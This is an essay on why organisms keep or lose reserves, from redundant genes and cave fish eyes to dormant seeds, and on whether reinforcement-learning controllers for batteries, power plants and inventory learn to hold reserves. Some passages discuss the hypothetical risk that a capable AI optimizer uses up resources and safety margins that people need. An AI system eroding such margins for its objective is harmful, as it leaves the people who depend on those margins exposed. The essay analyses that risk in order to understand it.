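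The genes that remain help show whether a genome shrank through selection for economy or through drift. *Pelagibacter* has very short gaps between genes and almost no broken remnants of old ones. *Buchnera* has accumulated slightly harmful changes even in genes it needs, which drift explains but selection for economy doesn't. It also makes large amounts of a protein that helps other proteins fold, probably to compensate for the damage.

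Mendonça and colleagues used such reduced genomes, mostly from parasites and symbionts, to test their hypothesis that predictable environments weaken selection for robustness. They found that these bacteria had lost duplicate genes more than whole gene families, often leaving only one gene in a family. Simulations suggested that genome shrinkage alone did not explain this pattern. The result fits the hypothesis, but life inside a host brings both steadier conditions and stronger genetic drift, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

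### Why cave fish lost their eyes

The Mexican tetra is a small fish that lives both in rivers and in dark caves. The river fish can see. The cave fish begin to grow eyes as embryos, but the eyes degenerate, and the adults are blind. Biologists still disagree about the cause.

Maintaining a single gene may take almost none of an animal's energy, but maintaining an eye takes a lot. Damian Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that vision, including the brain tissue that processes it, uses about 15% of the resting metabolism of a one-gram fish and about 5% of a larger one's. In a cave with little food, saving that much energy could matter a great deal. Eyes can also get injured or infected.

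Other evidence suggests that selection for better taste could have reduced the eyes as a side effect, even if having eyes was no disadvantage. William Jeffery's group found that a developmental gene called *sonic hedgehog* is active over a wider area in cave fish embryos than in river fish embryos. Increasing its activity in river fish gave them more taste buds, which should help in the dark, but also damaged their eyes.

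Meredith Protas and colleagues (2007) looked for signs of decay by crossing cave fish with river fish and locating the stretches of DNA that affect eye size. The cave version made the eye smaller at every location. They argued that drift would have produced both increases and decreases, as they found for pigment cells. But most random damage to eye genes would probably shrink the eye, which weakens their argument. The pigment result partly answers this objection, since random damage should also tend to reduce pigment.

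River fish sometimes enter the caves and breed, which brings back working eye genes. Reed Cartwright and colleagues calculated in 2017 that blindness needed an advantage of at least 0.5% to evolve despite this migration. Mutation alone would be too slow, so selection probably favored blind fish, but the calculation doesn't show whether they benefited from saving energy or from better taste. The basic difficulty, as Cooper noted in 2000, is that researchers have no population that is losing its eyes now, so they can't follow adaptation and loss together.

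### Removing genes on purpose

Bacteria often grow more slowly when researchers remove unused genes, which suggests that these genes are not only a burden. Hitomi, Ishii and Ying (2024), in *Experimental evolution for the recovery of growth loss due to genome reduction*, worked with an *E. coli* strain that had about 3,300 genes left and grew much more slowly than normal in a simple medium. Slow growth is also common in bacteria with synthetic genomes.

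One reason may be that some of the missing genes had backed each other up, as some duplicated yeast genes do. Large deletions can also upset the balance among the remaining genes. Natural selection would stop a noticeably harmful deletion from spreading, whereas engineers may keep it to get a smaller genome.

Lost growth can sometimes be regained. Hitomi and colleagues let nine populations of the reduced strain evolve for about 1,000 generations, and eight grew significantly faster by the end. Each population had acquired 2 to 13 mutations, and no mutation appeared in all nine. Their patterns of gene activity did not return to those of normal *E. coli*. The populations had evidently evolved different ways to grow faster without the missing genes.

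A more extreme case is a synthetic bacterium that researchers had cut from 901 genes to 493. Roy Moger-Reischer, Jay Lennon and colleagues reported in *Evolution of a minimal cell* (2023) that the cuts had reduced its fitness by more than half, and that it regained the lost fitness over 2,000 generations of evolution. So the deleted genes had contributed to growth, but the cell could recover without them under steady laboratory conditions.

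During their recovery, all nine *E. coli* populations also lost the ability to reach their ancestor's density when left to grow until they stopped. Throughout the experiment, researchers had moved the cells to fresh medium while they were still growing fast, so nothing had selected for high density. If fast growth traded off directly against density, the fastest-growing populations would have had the lowest densities, but they tended to have the highest. Hitomi and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline may have been neutral drift.

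## What the cases share, and whether biology refutes the claim about optimizers

Lineages often lose reserves they no longer use, but organisms whose conditions vary keep many of theirs. The table compares the reserves kept by yeast, flies, gut bacteria, desert plants, mammals and birds with abilities that some lineages have lost.

| Case | Form of slack | What it costs | What calls on it | How often | Why it persists |
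|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated yeast genes | Redundancy, mostly partial | Not measured, probably very little | Loss or failure of the other copy | Unknown | Many copies supply extra product or do a job of their own |
| Overlapping fly enhancers | Degeneracy | Not measured, probably very little | Heat, cold or a shortage of an activating protein | Unknown in the wild | Many have other jobs, and reliable gene activity may itself help |
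| Idle ribosomes in *E. coli* | Reserve capacity | About 15% of top growth rate | Arrival of rich food | Probably after each of the host's meals | Cells with the reserve speed up sooner |
| Dormant desert seeds | Bet-hedging | Fewer offspring in good years | Drought after sprouting | Some years, depending on the species | Higher long-run growth rate |
| Spare organ capacity and fat | Reserve capacity | Food for upkeep and, for fat, more danger from hawks | Cold, nursing, long nights | From every winter night to once a breeding season | Animals with too little starve or raise fewer young |
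| Unused abilities in bacteria and cave fish | Various | 1.4% of fitness for ribose use, up to 15% of resting metabolism for vision | Other foods, starvation, light | Never or almost never | Often it doesn't |

The reserves that clearly place a heavy burden on organisms are also the ones they use regularly. Idle ribosomes slow *E. coli* down, but its host eats every day, so the bacterium often needs them. Nobody knows how often wild yeast or flies need their backups, but these are probably only a slight burden. Reserves that are burdensome and never used tend to disappear. We would expect this pattern if burden and use together determine which reserves last. But six cases are too few to establish it, and the evidence is weakest on how often each reserve is needed.

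### Three reasons slack persists

Slack can persist because it raises its carriers' long-run growth rate, because it comes with a part that does another job, or because it reduces fitness too little for selection to remove it.

Idle ribosomes, dormant seeds and body fat probably persist because they raise long-run growth. The size of the reserve also tends to match the need for it. Desert plants with riskier lives keep more of their seeds dormant, and great tits were lighter when there were more hawks.

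Yeast's two proton pumps can replace each other, but this is a by-product, since each pump serves its own compartment. The redundancy of many overlapping enhancers may also be a by-product. Because a by-product can become useful later, it is often hard to tell whether selection preserves a backup for its value as a backup.

Mutation eventually breaks a gene that selection doesn't protect. Weak selection can therefore explain why slack disappears slowly, or why a recent duplicate is still there, but it can't explain a backup that has worked for 80 million years.

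Some apparently spare parts are needed under conditions that experiments leave out. Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, compare a bacterium to a Boeing 777, which has about 150,000 subsystem modules. In a wind tunnel, a 777 without nearly all of these would have roughly the same lift, mass and cruising speed. The missing modules control the airplane in real flight and are not duplicates. Csete and Doyle think the many *E. coli* genes that look dispensable in the laboratory are similar, and probably help the cell cope with changing conditions. This agrees with the estimate that untested conditions explain more of yeast's dispensable genes than backup does.

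### The argument that biology is a counterexample

According to the margin-consumption thesis, a capable optimizer uses up every unprotected margin. We might therefore expect billions of years of selection to have left organisms with almost no slack. They have plenty, so the thesis looks false.

The examples for this argument come from writers who contrast nature with human design. In *Beware those Black Swans*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2010) notes that people have two eyes, two lungs and two kidneys, each with more capacity than they ordinarily need, and he regards this redundancy as insurance. He writes that an economist would find it inefficient to carry a second kidney across the savannah, and might prefer that everyone share a central one. Such "naive optimisation", he argues, would kill you at the first accident. In *Hormesis Is Redundancy* (2012), Taleb adds that human designs tend to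 be overoptimized, and describes debt as the opposite of redundancy.

In *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency, but Nature Favors Resilience*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi (2021) makes a related argument. He defines efficiency as optimal adaptation to an existing environment, and resilience as the ability to adapt to large or sudden changes. His example of efficiency without resilience is the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the software responded as if the plane were stalling and made it dive, which led to two crashes.

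Vardi uses sexual reproduction as his example of resilience. Computer scientists have better ways to search for good solutions than combining and mutating earlier ones, yet almost all animals reproduce sexually. He argues that sex favors genes that work well with many different partners, which makes a species more adaptable. He concludes that nature favored resilience over efficiency for the sake of long-term survival.

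Neither Taleb nor Vardi discusses the margin-consumption thesis, and their examples support it at least as well as they count against it. Two kidneys are weak evidence of insurance, since bodily symmetry could explain them. But if the second kidney is insurance, as Taleb says, his economist's mistake is leaving accidents out of the calculation. An optimizer that counted accidents would keep the kidney if it saved enough lives to be worth carrying. So in Taleb's story an optimizer removes a margin because its objective doesn't protect it, as the thesis predicts.

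Vardi's conclusion also needs a correction, because selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits. The mechanism he describes relies only on immediate effects. Sex combines each gene with different genes in every generation, so a gene that works with only a few others does badly right away. The species becomes more adaptable as a by-product.

### How fitness protects a reserve

The main reply to the counterexample is that selection for fitness preserves many reserves, though only indirectly. Over many meals, a cell's idle ribosomes affect how many descendants it leaves, whereas the manager's reserve never affected her pay.

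Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, built a computer model that shows how much the objective matters. Each organism is a 16-by-16 grid of filled and empty squares. Sparks hit the grid, mostly near the upper left corner. A spark on a filled square destroys that square and all the filled squares connected to it. Fitness is the share of the grid that is still filled afterward. Rows of empty squares are slack because they take up space that could be filled, but they stop the damage from spreading.

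The model has two types of organism that differ only in how the researchers calculated fitness. For the "tortoises" they averaged over all possible sparks, weighted by how likely each was. For the "hares" they used only the single spark that landed in that generation.

Both types evolved barriers where sparks were common. The tortoises also kept a barrier near the opposite corner, where sparks were rare. The hares lost theirs, so they had higher fitness most of the time and took nearly all of the 1,000 places in the population. Then a spark would land in that corner and kill almost all of them. The hares came back each time only because the researchers reserved 50 places for each type. Without reserved places, one type took over early by luck. The tortoises lasted indefinitely if they took over, but the hares eventually died out. Without any sparks, every organism would evolve into a completely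 filled grid.

The researchers chose the two measures of fitness, and that choice partly determined the result. Still, the model shows that the same optimization process can keep or remove a reserve, depending on whether the objective includes the rare event.

Real organisms are closer to the hares, because selection acts on events that happen rather than on an average of events that might happen. In *Studies On Slack*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a planet where a solar flare kills all unshielded animals once in an eon. The shield reduces fitness slightly between flares, so it almost disappears, like the gene that protected against rare heat waves. When the flare comes, the only survivors are the few that have recently regained the shield by mutation.

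Whether any animals survive then depends on population size. Suppose one newborn in a million gains a shield by mutation, and shielded animals leave 1% fewer offspring. In a large population, the shielded share settles at the mutation rate divided by the disadvantage, or one in 10,000. A population of a million would have about 100 survivors. In a population of 10,000, a shielded mutant appears only about once in 100 generations and its descendants usually die out soon, so the flare would probably kill every animal.

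Selection may not keep a reserve even when the environment changes often. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* models mutations that help in one environment and do harm in another. Even when the environment changed at random, such a mutation could be much more likely to take over than one with the same average benefit spread evenly across environments, because a specialized lineage can take advantage of a long run of favorable conditions. This advantage could be more than a millionfold when specialist mutations were rare, but it was smaller when many lineages could specialize, because they then competed with one another.

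### Slack that fitness does not protect

The reply works well for reserves that raise long-run growth. Redundancy that arises as a by-product is harder to explain. Selection maintains each of yeast's proton pumps, but it may not maintain their ability to replace each other. If it doesn't, that spare capacity has lasted without selection protecting it.

To account for this, the thesis needs the added condition that the optimizer gains something by using up the margin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof depends on the same condition. The manager met this condition, but a yeast cell would gain nothing if its pumps became less alike, because the overlap uses no extra resources.

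The hardest case is an unused gene that only slightly reduces fitness. It uses resources and nothing protects it from removal, but selection may leave it in place for a very long time. The claim about optimizers can be defended here only by saying that selection in a small population isn't a capable enough optimizer to remove the gene. If so, more effective selection should leave less of this waste. The compact genome of the abundant ocean bacterium *Pelagibacter* fits that prediction, although scarce food could also make the same waste more harmful there.

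With these qualifications, the thesis risks explaining any outcome. We can call a reserve protected if it lasts and unprotected if it disappears. If an unprotected reserve lasts anyway, we can say that keeping it didn't reduce fitness or that the optimizer was too weak to remove it. We can test the thesis only if we measure how much keeping a reserve reduces fitness, and how often the reserve is used, before finding out whether it lasts.

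Suppose researchers remove only a reserve from a bacterium and find that the reserve had slowed its growth by 1%. They then keep populations that have the reserve in constant conditions where it is never useful, and check that mutations can remove it. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a mutation with advantage s has about a 2s chance of taking over a population of size N, and doing so takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 1% and a population of a million, that is a 2% chance and about 2,800 generations. If hundreds of such mutants arose early on, and most of the populations still had the full reserve after 20,000 generations, the result would count against the thesis.

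Lenski's *E. coli* populations come close to this test. Those with normal mutation rates kept most of their unused abilities, but researchers haven't measured how much keeping most of these abilities reduces fitness, so this isn't clear evidence against the thesis. They did measure the fitness benefit of losing the ribose genes, and those genes almost completely disappeared.

Mori and colleagues' model predicts the size of the reserve, so a more demanding test would be to let *E. coli* evolve with feasts of different lengths. If bacteria given eight-hour feasts still had a 7% reserve after thousands of generations, instead of the predicted 2% or so, either the thesis or the model of the reserve's benefit would be wrong. Removing part of the reserve and measuring growth would help show which.

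### Stronger and more farsighted optimizers

Even if selection behaves as the thesis predicts, a human planner or an AI system may treat reserves differently. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000 and has only a 6% chance of doing so. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

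Selection is also poor at producing changes that help only in combination. Alexander imagines animals that could evolve an eye from three parts. Each part makes an animal eat 1% more and is useless without the other two, so under intense competition the first disappears before the second can arise. The same obstacle can preserve redundancy. If an enhancer's backup function shares binding sites with its main function, removing the backup may take several mutations that would each do harm alone, whereas a designer could make them all at once.

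A stronger optimizer might therefore remove by-products that organisms keep, if it had some use for the resources. It could also remove costs too small for selection to act on. In this respect, the slack in organisms may make the thesis look weaker than it would be for a capable AI system. (Human designers can't yet do this reliably with cells, as the poor growth of bacteria with deliberately reduced genomes shows.)

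Slow optimization can also protect useful reserves. In a variant of the grid model, Zhou and colleagues replaced the tortoises with organisms that had the hares' measure of fitness but mutated more slowly. The results were similar, though the barriers took longer to develop. A slowly changing lineage loses fewer of its barriers between rare sparks, while an optimizer that adapts quickly to recent events could lose them all.

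However, a planner with foresight could keep reserves that selection would remove. Alexander points out that an "Evolution Czar" concerned for the whole species would have all the animals keep their shields. A single animal that kept its shield would lose ground to unshielded competitors, but a planner who controls the whole population can ensure there are none.

A planner with foresight will keep reserves for a rare event only if it also cares about that event. Zhou and colleagues note that an engineer could knowingly choose a hare's design and risk disaster for better short-term performance. Good forecasts can also make some reserves unnecessary, as reliable cues do for desert plants. So a more capable optimizer might keep either more slack than evolution does or less, depending on its objective and what it can predict.

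### Reserves against familiar hazards

Taleb presents nature's redundancy as a defense against "Black Swans", high-impact events outside ordinary expectations. This claim is much stronger than the claim that organisms keep reserves, since a reserve that evolved because of droughts may not help against a new disease.

The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle developed this objection in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, using a model of a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. In the model, a spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, each where it would most increase the expected number left after a fire. The resulting forest was dense, and on average more than 90% of the grid still had trees after a spark. Firebreaks were concentrated where sparks were common, and large unbroken blocks of trees stood where sparks were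 rare.

A smaller example shows what goes wrong when sparks start landing in different places. Suppose 90% of sparks land in one tenth of a forest, and there is only enough money for one firebreak. The best plan is to separate that tenth from the rest. Then 90% of fires burn a tenth of the forest and 10% burn the other nine-tenths, for an average loss of 18%. If sparks later become equally likely everywhere, the average loss rises to 82%. A firebreak through the middle would have given an average loss of 50% in both cases.

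A well-planned forest is also vulnerable to flaws in its design. One tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through, whereas one more tree makes little difference in a random forest. Designers can guard against flaws and unexpected sparks, but doing so lowers the forest's yield. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), Carlson and Doyle claim that this combination of robustness and fragility is unavoidable in complex systems and not just an accident of evolution or engineering.

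They also say that the forest isn't a realistic model of any particular system. The evidence from biology comes mostly from other models. Stromberg and Carlson (2006), in *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence*, modeled how the immune system ages. As memory cells formed during earlier infections gradually replace cells that have not yet encountered one, the modeled system gets better at handling common infections and worse at handling rare ones, even if none of its parts wear out. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, looked for the same combination in three models of how cells control their division, and found that fragile mechanisms were molecular targets in clinical cancer trials. Doctors can make use of such weak points, and presumably parasites can too.

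Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to mass extinctions. Microbes deep underground live in nearly constant conditions and are protected from meteor impacts, while life on the surface is much more exposed. The researchers suggest that surface life could become diverse but fragile because large impacts had become rare, so specialists that could not survive one had time to spread. On this view, the rarity of a disaster can matter more than its violence. This is speculation, but it fits the seed model, in which selection removes dormant seeds if bad years are too rare.

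Protective parts can create weaknesses. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue that biological and technological systems become complex mainly to gain robustness, and that the complexity then becomes a source of fragility. The immune system protects against parasites, but it can also attack the body. Csete and Doyle describe how a small immune attack on the bile ducts can damage the liver and eventually cause almost any organ to fail. In *Degeneracy*, Whitacre explains that selection can still favor a protective part, but only if the conditions it protects against outweigh the ones it makes worse in combined frequency and severity.

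Less coordinated optimization may provide broader protection. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided the model forest among several owners, each acting in their own interest. As the number of owners grew, the trees became more evenly distributed and the protection followed the pattern of lightning less closely. The forest still withstood fires well, partly because neighbors ended up cooperating. With an intermediate number of owners, it was robust to the usual lightning and not very fragile to a change in the pattern.

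These models weaken the argument that evolved slack is general insurance. Some slack may still help against new hazards by chance, because a part with a different structure can survive a hazard that disables its counterpart. But selection can't have adjusted the amount of this protection to hazards that had never occurred.

### Whose reserves fitness protects

Selection favors a reserve when it helps the lineage that carries it. Selection doesn't protect the reserves of that lineage's prey, hosts or rivals unless their loss in turn harms the lineage. A rabbit's fat reserve, for example, is food for a fox. Yudkowsky writes of "evolutions" in the plural because fox evolution and rabbit evolution work against each other.

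Alexander describes how foxes can multiply until they run short of the rabbits they depend on, and then starve in large numbers. They would do better as a group if they all bred less, but a fox that breeds more than its neighbors leaves more descendants.

Alexander also recounts an experiment in which researchers tried to select for restraint in insects by killing off groups that grew too large and giving better conditions to groups that stayed small. They hoped the insects would evolve to have fewer young, but the insects evolved to eat one another's young, which let parents have many offspring of their own while the group stayed small. The researchers had rewarded small groups without protecting the young, so this is a fairly direct example of margin consumption in a living population.

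This distinction limits what biology can tell us about AI. The thesis is worrying mainly because an AI system might use up resources and safety margins that people need, and less because it might neglect its own. The slack inside organisms offers little reassurance about the first risk, since it mostly protects the organisms that carry it. Relations between foxes and rabbits, or between parasites and hosts, are a closer comparison.

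Selection can restrain competitors when they belong to a larger unit that also competes. An animal's cells could multiply at one another's expense, but the animal would soon die if they did. Selection among animals has therefore favored genes that make dangerous cells self-destruct and immune systems that kill those that don't. Alexander argues that this works because the animal's cells share genetic rules that can themselves evolve. Foxes have no comparable shared rules limiting how many young they raise.

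## Which training conditions would make an AI system keep reserves

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more. The people training it can choose what to reward and which situations it meets, and whether it learns to hold back fuel, stock or battery charge depends on both choices.

### When a reserve pays for itself

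Suppose a unit of reserve lowers the reward by 1 at every step and prevents a loss of 50 in a shortage. If shortages occur in a fraction p of steps, the reserve changes the average reward per step by 50p − 1. The reserve therefore increases the average reward only if shortages occur in more than 2% of steps. If it prevented a loss of 500, the threshold would be 0.2%.

The same rule sets the size of the reserve, because each additional spare unit is needed less often. If one spare unit would be useful in 10% of steps, a second in 5%, a third in 2.5% and a fourth in 1.25%, the system should keep three spares.

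An AI system can learn to keep reserves only from shortages that occur during training. Suppose a shortage loses the system 50,000 points and occurs on average once in 10,000 steps. A reserve that prevents this loss saves an average of 5 points per step, so it is well worth keeping if it uses 1 point per step. But a training run of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no such shortage, and the reserve then looks like waste. Trainers can make shortages more common in simulation, but if they make them too common, the system will keep reserves that aren't worthwhile in real use.

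The reward also has to include the loss. If a shortage harms only customers and the reward counts only sales, the 50 becomes 0, and no frequency of shortages is high enough to favor reserves. This was the manager's situation. A trainer can subtract the customers' losses from the reward, or require a minimum reserve and expect the system to keep about that much.

Even a frequent and costly shortage doesn't justify a reserve if the system can respond in time. Imagine a computing service whose demand can grow by ten servers' worth a minute. If a new server takes five minutes to start, the service needs up to 50 idle ones, but if it takes six seconds, one is enough. (The best ribosome reserve in *E. coli* shrinks in longer feasts partly for this reason, since the cell has time to build more.)

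A system that can recognize calm conditions should apply the 2% rule to calm and dangerous periods separately. If shortages occur in 3% of steps and nothing predicts them, the system does better by always keeping a reserve. If instead a warning signal is on in a tenth of steps, and a quarter of those steps have shortages, then shortages occur in only about 0.6% of the remaining steps, and the system does better by dropping its reserve there. But if the signal stops working after training, shortages will occur when the system has no reserve.

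### Average returns and long-run growth

Standard reinforcement learning can favor keeping no reserve even when shortages are frequent, severe and fully counted in the reward. It maximizes the expected return, which is the total reward averaged over all possible training episodes. In the desert example, that average is highest when every seed germinates, although plants that hold seeds back almost always end up with more.

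Longer episodes might seem to fix this, because the losses then have time to compound. They don't change the calculation. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the yearly growth factors, and the years are independent, then

E[X₁ × X₂ × … × X₁₀] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[X₁₀],

where E means the expected value. Germinating every seed gives the highest average factor in each year, so it also gives the highest expected total after ten years or a thousand.

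A logarithmic reward changes the answer because it turns the product into a sum. The system then maximizes the average logarithm of the yearly factor, and so maximizes long-run growth. If all the seeds germinate, the logarithm is 2.3 in a good year and −2.3 in a bad one, for an average of 0. If 51% germinate, the logarithms are about 1.72 and −0.71, for an average of 0.5.

Penalizing ruin can also work, but the penalty may have to be enormous. Suppose the trainer penalizes the system whenever a ten-year episode ends with fewer seeds than it began with. This happens in 38% of episodes if all the seeds germinate and in 5% with the best hedge. But full germination yields about 10.7 million more seeds per starting seed, on average, than the best hedge, so the penalty has to be worth about 33 million seeds per starting seed to make hedging the better choice, and more in longer episodes.

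*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a gambling game. A player starts with 100 and stakes some fraction of their money on each toss of a coin. Heads pays half the stake and tails takes 40% of it. Staking everything raises the expected total by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a typical player who stakes everything loses about 5% per toss. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), ten simulated players staked everything on each of 1,000 tosses, and all ended with almost nothing.

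The best stake for long-run growth is a quarter of the player's money, with three-quarters kept in reserve. This earns only about 0.6% per toss, but after 1,000 tosses a typical player would have about 500 times the starting amount. PPO, a common learning algorithm, did not find this strategy. Its players lost less than those who staked everything, but they still lost money.

Baumann and colleagues describe three remedies that produced winning players. The first learns from data a transformation of the reward similar to a logarithm. The second, from *Beyond expected value* (2025), adds an estimate of long-run growth to the training objective. The third makes the player face the same choice many times within an episode, which seems to contradict the calculation above. It can work because the lucky runs that dominate the expected value become so rare in long episodes that a system trained on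 a limited number of episodes almost never encounters one. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

Episode length does matter when a loss ends the run for good. In another of their examples, a delivery robot earns 90 points per trip on a direct route and 80 on a safe one. The direct route carries a 1% chance per trip that the robot is destroyed. For a single trip, the direct route is still better, averaging 89 points. Over about 23 trips or more, the safe route has the higher expected total, because a destroyed robot earns nothing further. A system that maximizes expected return can therefore learn this kind of caution if it is trained over a long enough horizon.

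### Batteries that also serve as backup

An electricity provider in Texas that manages its customers' home batteries can profit by discharging them when power is expensive, but the households need that charge if the grid fails. *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets* (Vemula and Gajula, 2026) studies this conflict in a simulation of 100 Houston homes, using real prices and county outage records. An outage counted as covered if the battery met all of a home's demand for the first five hours, or until power returned if that was sooner.

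They used PPO to train controllers that decided when to trade and how much charge to hold back. Half of the training episodes they proposed were near recorded outages, so shortages were common. In ten of the runs, the reward included a penalty for each kilowatt-hour a home lacked during those five hours. The penalty was $5 in five of these runs and $20 in the other five. Within each group, only the random numbers used in training differed.

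| Penalty per missing kilowatt-hour | Average charge in each of the five runs | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 20%, 45%, 94%, 94%, 97% | 70% |
| $20 | 11%, 57%, 90%, 96%, 99% | 70% |

Quadrupling the penalty did not visibly change the mean, and whether the batteries stayed nearly full or nearly empty depended on chance. All ten controllers earned less than a simple rule that kept 20% in reserve, and three also covered fewer outages. So a system can fail to learn a useful reserve even when shortages are frequent and affect its reward. More training or a different algorithm might give steadier results.

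The actions available to the controller also seemed to matter. With a $5 penalty for all missing energy, three controllers that could set a reserve level kept average charges of 39%, 97% and 98%. Two others, which could trade but had no reserve setting, kept 13% and 14%, although in principle they could have kept more by trading less. There were too few runs to be sure, but the results suggest that a system learns to keep a reserve more easily when it can set one directly.

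The researchers selected the controller that did best in 2024. It kept the batteries 94% charged on average and covered 96% of that year's outages, compared with 75% for the 20% rule. It also beat the rule in two severe storms that year. But in Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, which the researchers had left out of training, the controller covered only 70% of outages, compared with 91% for the rule.

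From 2021 to 2025, Texas had 107 days with very high power prices and 28 with at least 250,000 customers without power. Only four days had both, all during Uri. The controller's training had therefore included outages and strong reasons to sell power, but rarely both on such a scale. That may be why it did badly during the storm, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The model forest was similarly weak when sparks fell in an unfamiliar pattern.

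The same controller covered 98% of outages in Uri with an added rule that charged the batteries to 90% during weather alerts. But a battery may need up to four hours to charge that far, and alerts often come too late. Of 41 county outages that affected at least 5% of customers, 85% began during an active alert, but only 19.5% began after an alert had been active continuously for at least four hours. A standing reserve is still useful in the other cases, because the outage can begin before the battery finishes charging.

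Vemula and Gajula also tested a rule that drops most of the reserve in calm conditions. It keeps only 10% charge until the forecast risk of a county outage reaches 10%, then raises the target to five hours of backup power. In Houston in 2024, it earned about $10 more per home per year than the 20% rule and covered 86.5% of outages instead of 75%, though the gain in coverage was uncertain. In San Antonio that year, it again earned more but covered 91% of outages, compared with 98% under the 20% rule. Houston in 2025 showed a smaller difference in the same direction. These results show the risk of dropping reserves, but not that a learning system would drop them, because the researchers wrote the rule themselves.

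### Spare power plants

All the battery controllers trained with outages, so the results can't show how much charge they would have held without outages. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026) made that kind of comparison with power plants in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*. In a simulation of the Irish grid, their controllers chose which of 51 plants to run each hour for three days. Future demand was known exactly, and the cheapest schedule used 12.9 plants on average. Controllers that learned from scratch ran about twice as many, at 39–64% higher cost.

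The researchers suspected that the spare plants guarded against shortages caused by the training itself. Reinforcement learning finds better actions partly by trying random ones, so during training a plant that the grid needed would sometimes switch off by chance. A spare plant typically costs $1,000–3,000 an hour, while each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs $12,533. If losing a plant leaves 100 megawatt-hours unmet, the shortage costs about $1.25 million. By the threshold rule, a spare that costs $2,000 an hour is worth keeping if it prevents such a shortage more than about once every 630 hours. Random switching during training happened far more often than that.

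To test this, Pramita and O'Sullivan started with a controller that had learned to imitate near-optimal schedules and ran few spare plants. They continued its training while randomly reversing some of its decisions, then tested it without the reversals. The last column includes penalties for unmet demand.

| Chance of reversing each decision in training | Plants running in the test | Best number in training, estimated with a simple rule | Cost above the optimum in the test |
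|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0 | 14.7 | 4.5% |
| 2% | 17.2 | 16.9 | 13% |
| 5% | 17.0 | 18.0 | 17% |
| 10% | 17.8 | 22.4 | 33% |
| 20% | 19.1 | 27.8 | 62% |

This is direct evidence that disruption during training can make a learned controller keep a larger reserve. The spare plants also remained after the disruption stopped. The reserve was close to the estimated best size at low rates of disruption but much smaller than that at high rates, though at 20% it was still growing when training ended.

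Power was less reliable despite the larger reserve. The share of three-day tests with practically no unmet demand fell from 75% with no reversals in training to 44% with 20% reversals. Heavy disruption had taught the controller to run more plants but had made it worse at choosing which to run and when.

Random reversals differ from real breakdowns, and knowing future demand exactly removes one of the main reasons to keep spare plants. Disruption was also not the only reason the number of plants grew, because another type of learning controller went from 12.7 plants to about 19–22 with almost no random switching. Pramita and O'Sullivan tentatively attribute this increase to its evaluating each plant separately.

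### When the reward leaves the reserve out

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared controllers with different rewards. The task was to run 54 generators on a simulated network with British demand, keeping 5% spare capacity without overloading any lines. A controller rewarded only for low cost spent £1.58 million a day, but it fell short of the required reserve in 7% of time steps and overloaded lines in 36%. A controller with penalties for both violations always kept the reserve and overloaded lines in 6% of time steps, but it spent £3.50 million a day. The extra £1.92 million paid for both the reserve and the reduction in overloads.

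The penalized controller still kept its full reserve in tests with 15% more demand or 15% less line capacity. We would expect this when the objective itself includes the reserve, as it did for the manager under regulation. The result doesn't show that the controller would have learned to keep a reserve by experiencing shortages.

More surprisingly, the cost-only controller had enough spare capacity 93% of the time, though it received no reward for this. Generators add capacity in large blocks and can't always shut down immediately, so meeting demand probably left some spare capacity as a by-product.

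Pan and colleagues also simulated the power supply of a data center. On a typical day, its learned controller charged a battery when electricity was cheap and discharged it when prices peaked. The stored energy could help in a power cut, but the pattern reflects trading on price rather than keeping a reserve for emergencies.

### Warehouses and grid competitions

Companies sometimes build in a reserve instead of relying on training to produce one. *DeepStock* (2026) describes a learned system that by October 2025 was restocking all the products on Alibaba's consumer retail platform. Its developers built in a rule from inventory theory, under which each order brings stock up to a target level. This made training more reliable and the orders easier to understand.

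*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the system relearns its strategy about every six weeks from the latest 90 days of data. If a serious supply failure came once every two years, about 88% of those 90-day periods would contain none. Ordinary variation in demand would still give the system a reason to hold stock, but the rare failure usually would not. This resembles how organisms lose unused abilities in constant conditions, except that Alibaba can change the training data or the target rule. To measure how much supply failures matter, researchers would have to train the same system with and without them and compare the stock it holds.

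In a series of competitions from 2019 to 2023, AI systems had to keep simulated power grids running by switching lines and changing how they connect. Later versions added an opponent that cut lines. When a line goes out, its power shifts to other lines, so unused line capacity serves as a reserve.

Here, too, designers set part of the margin themselves. According to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), an early winning system did not act until the load on a line reached a warning level, and all later solutions used a similar threshold.

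*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that learned controllers struggle against an opponent that cuts power lines. The attacks may be too severe, since cutting certain lines makes the small test grid almost inoperable. Such training gives a system no incentive to keep a reserve, because spare capacity doesn't increase its reward if the grid fails anyway. Disruptions can encourage reserves only if a system with reserves can survive them.

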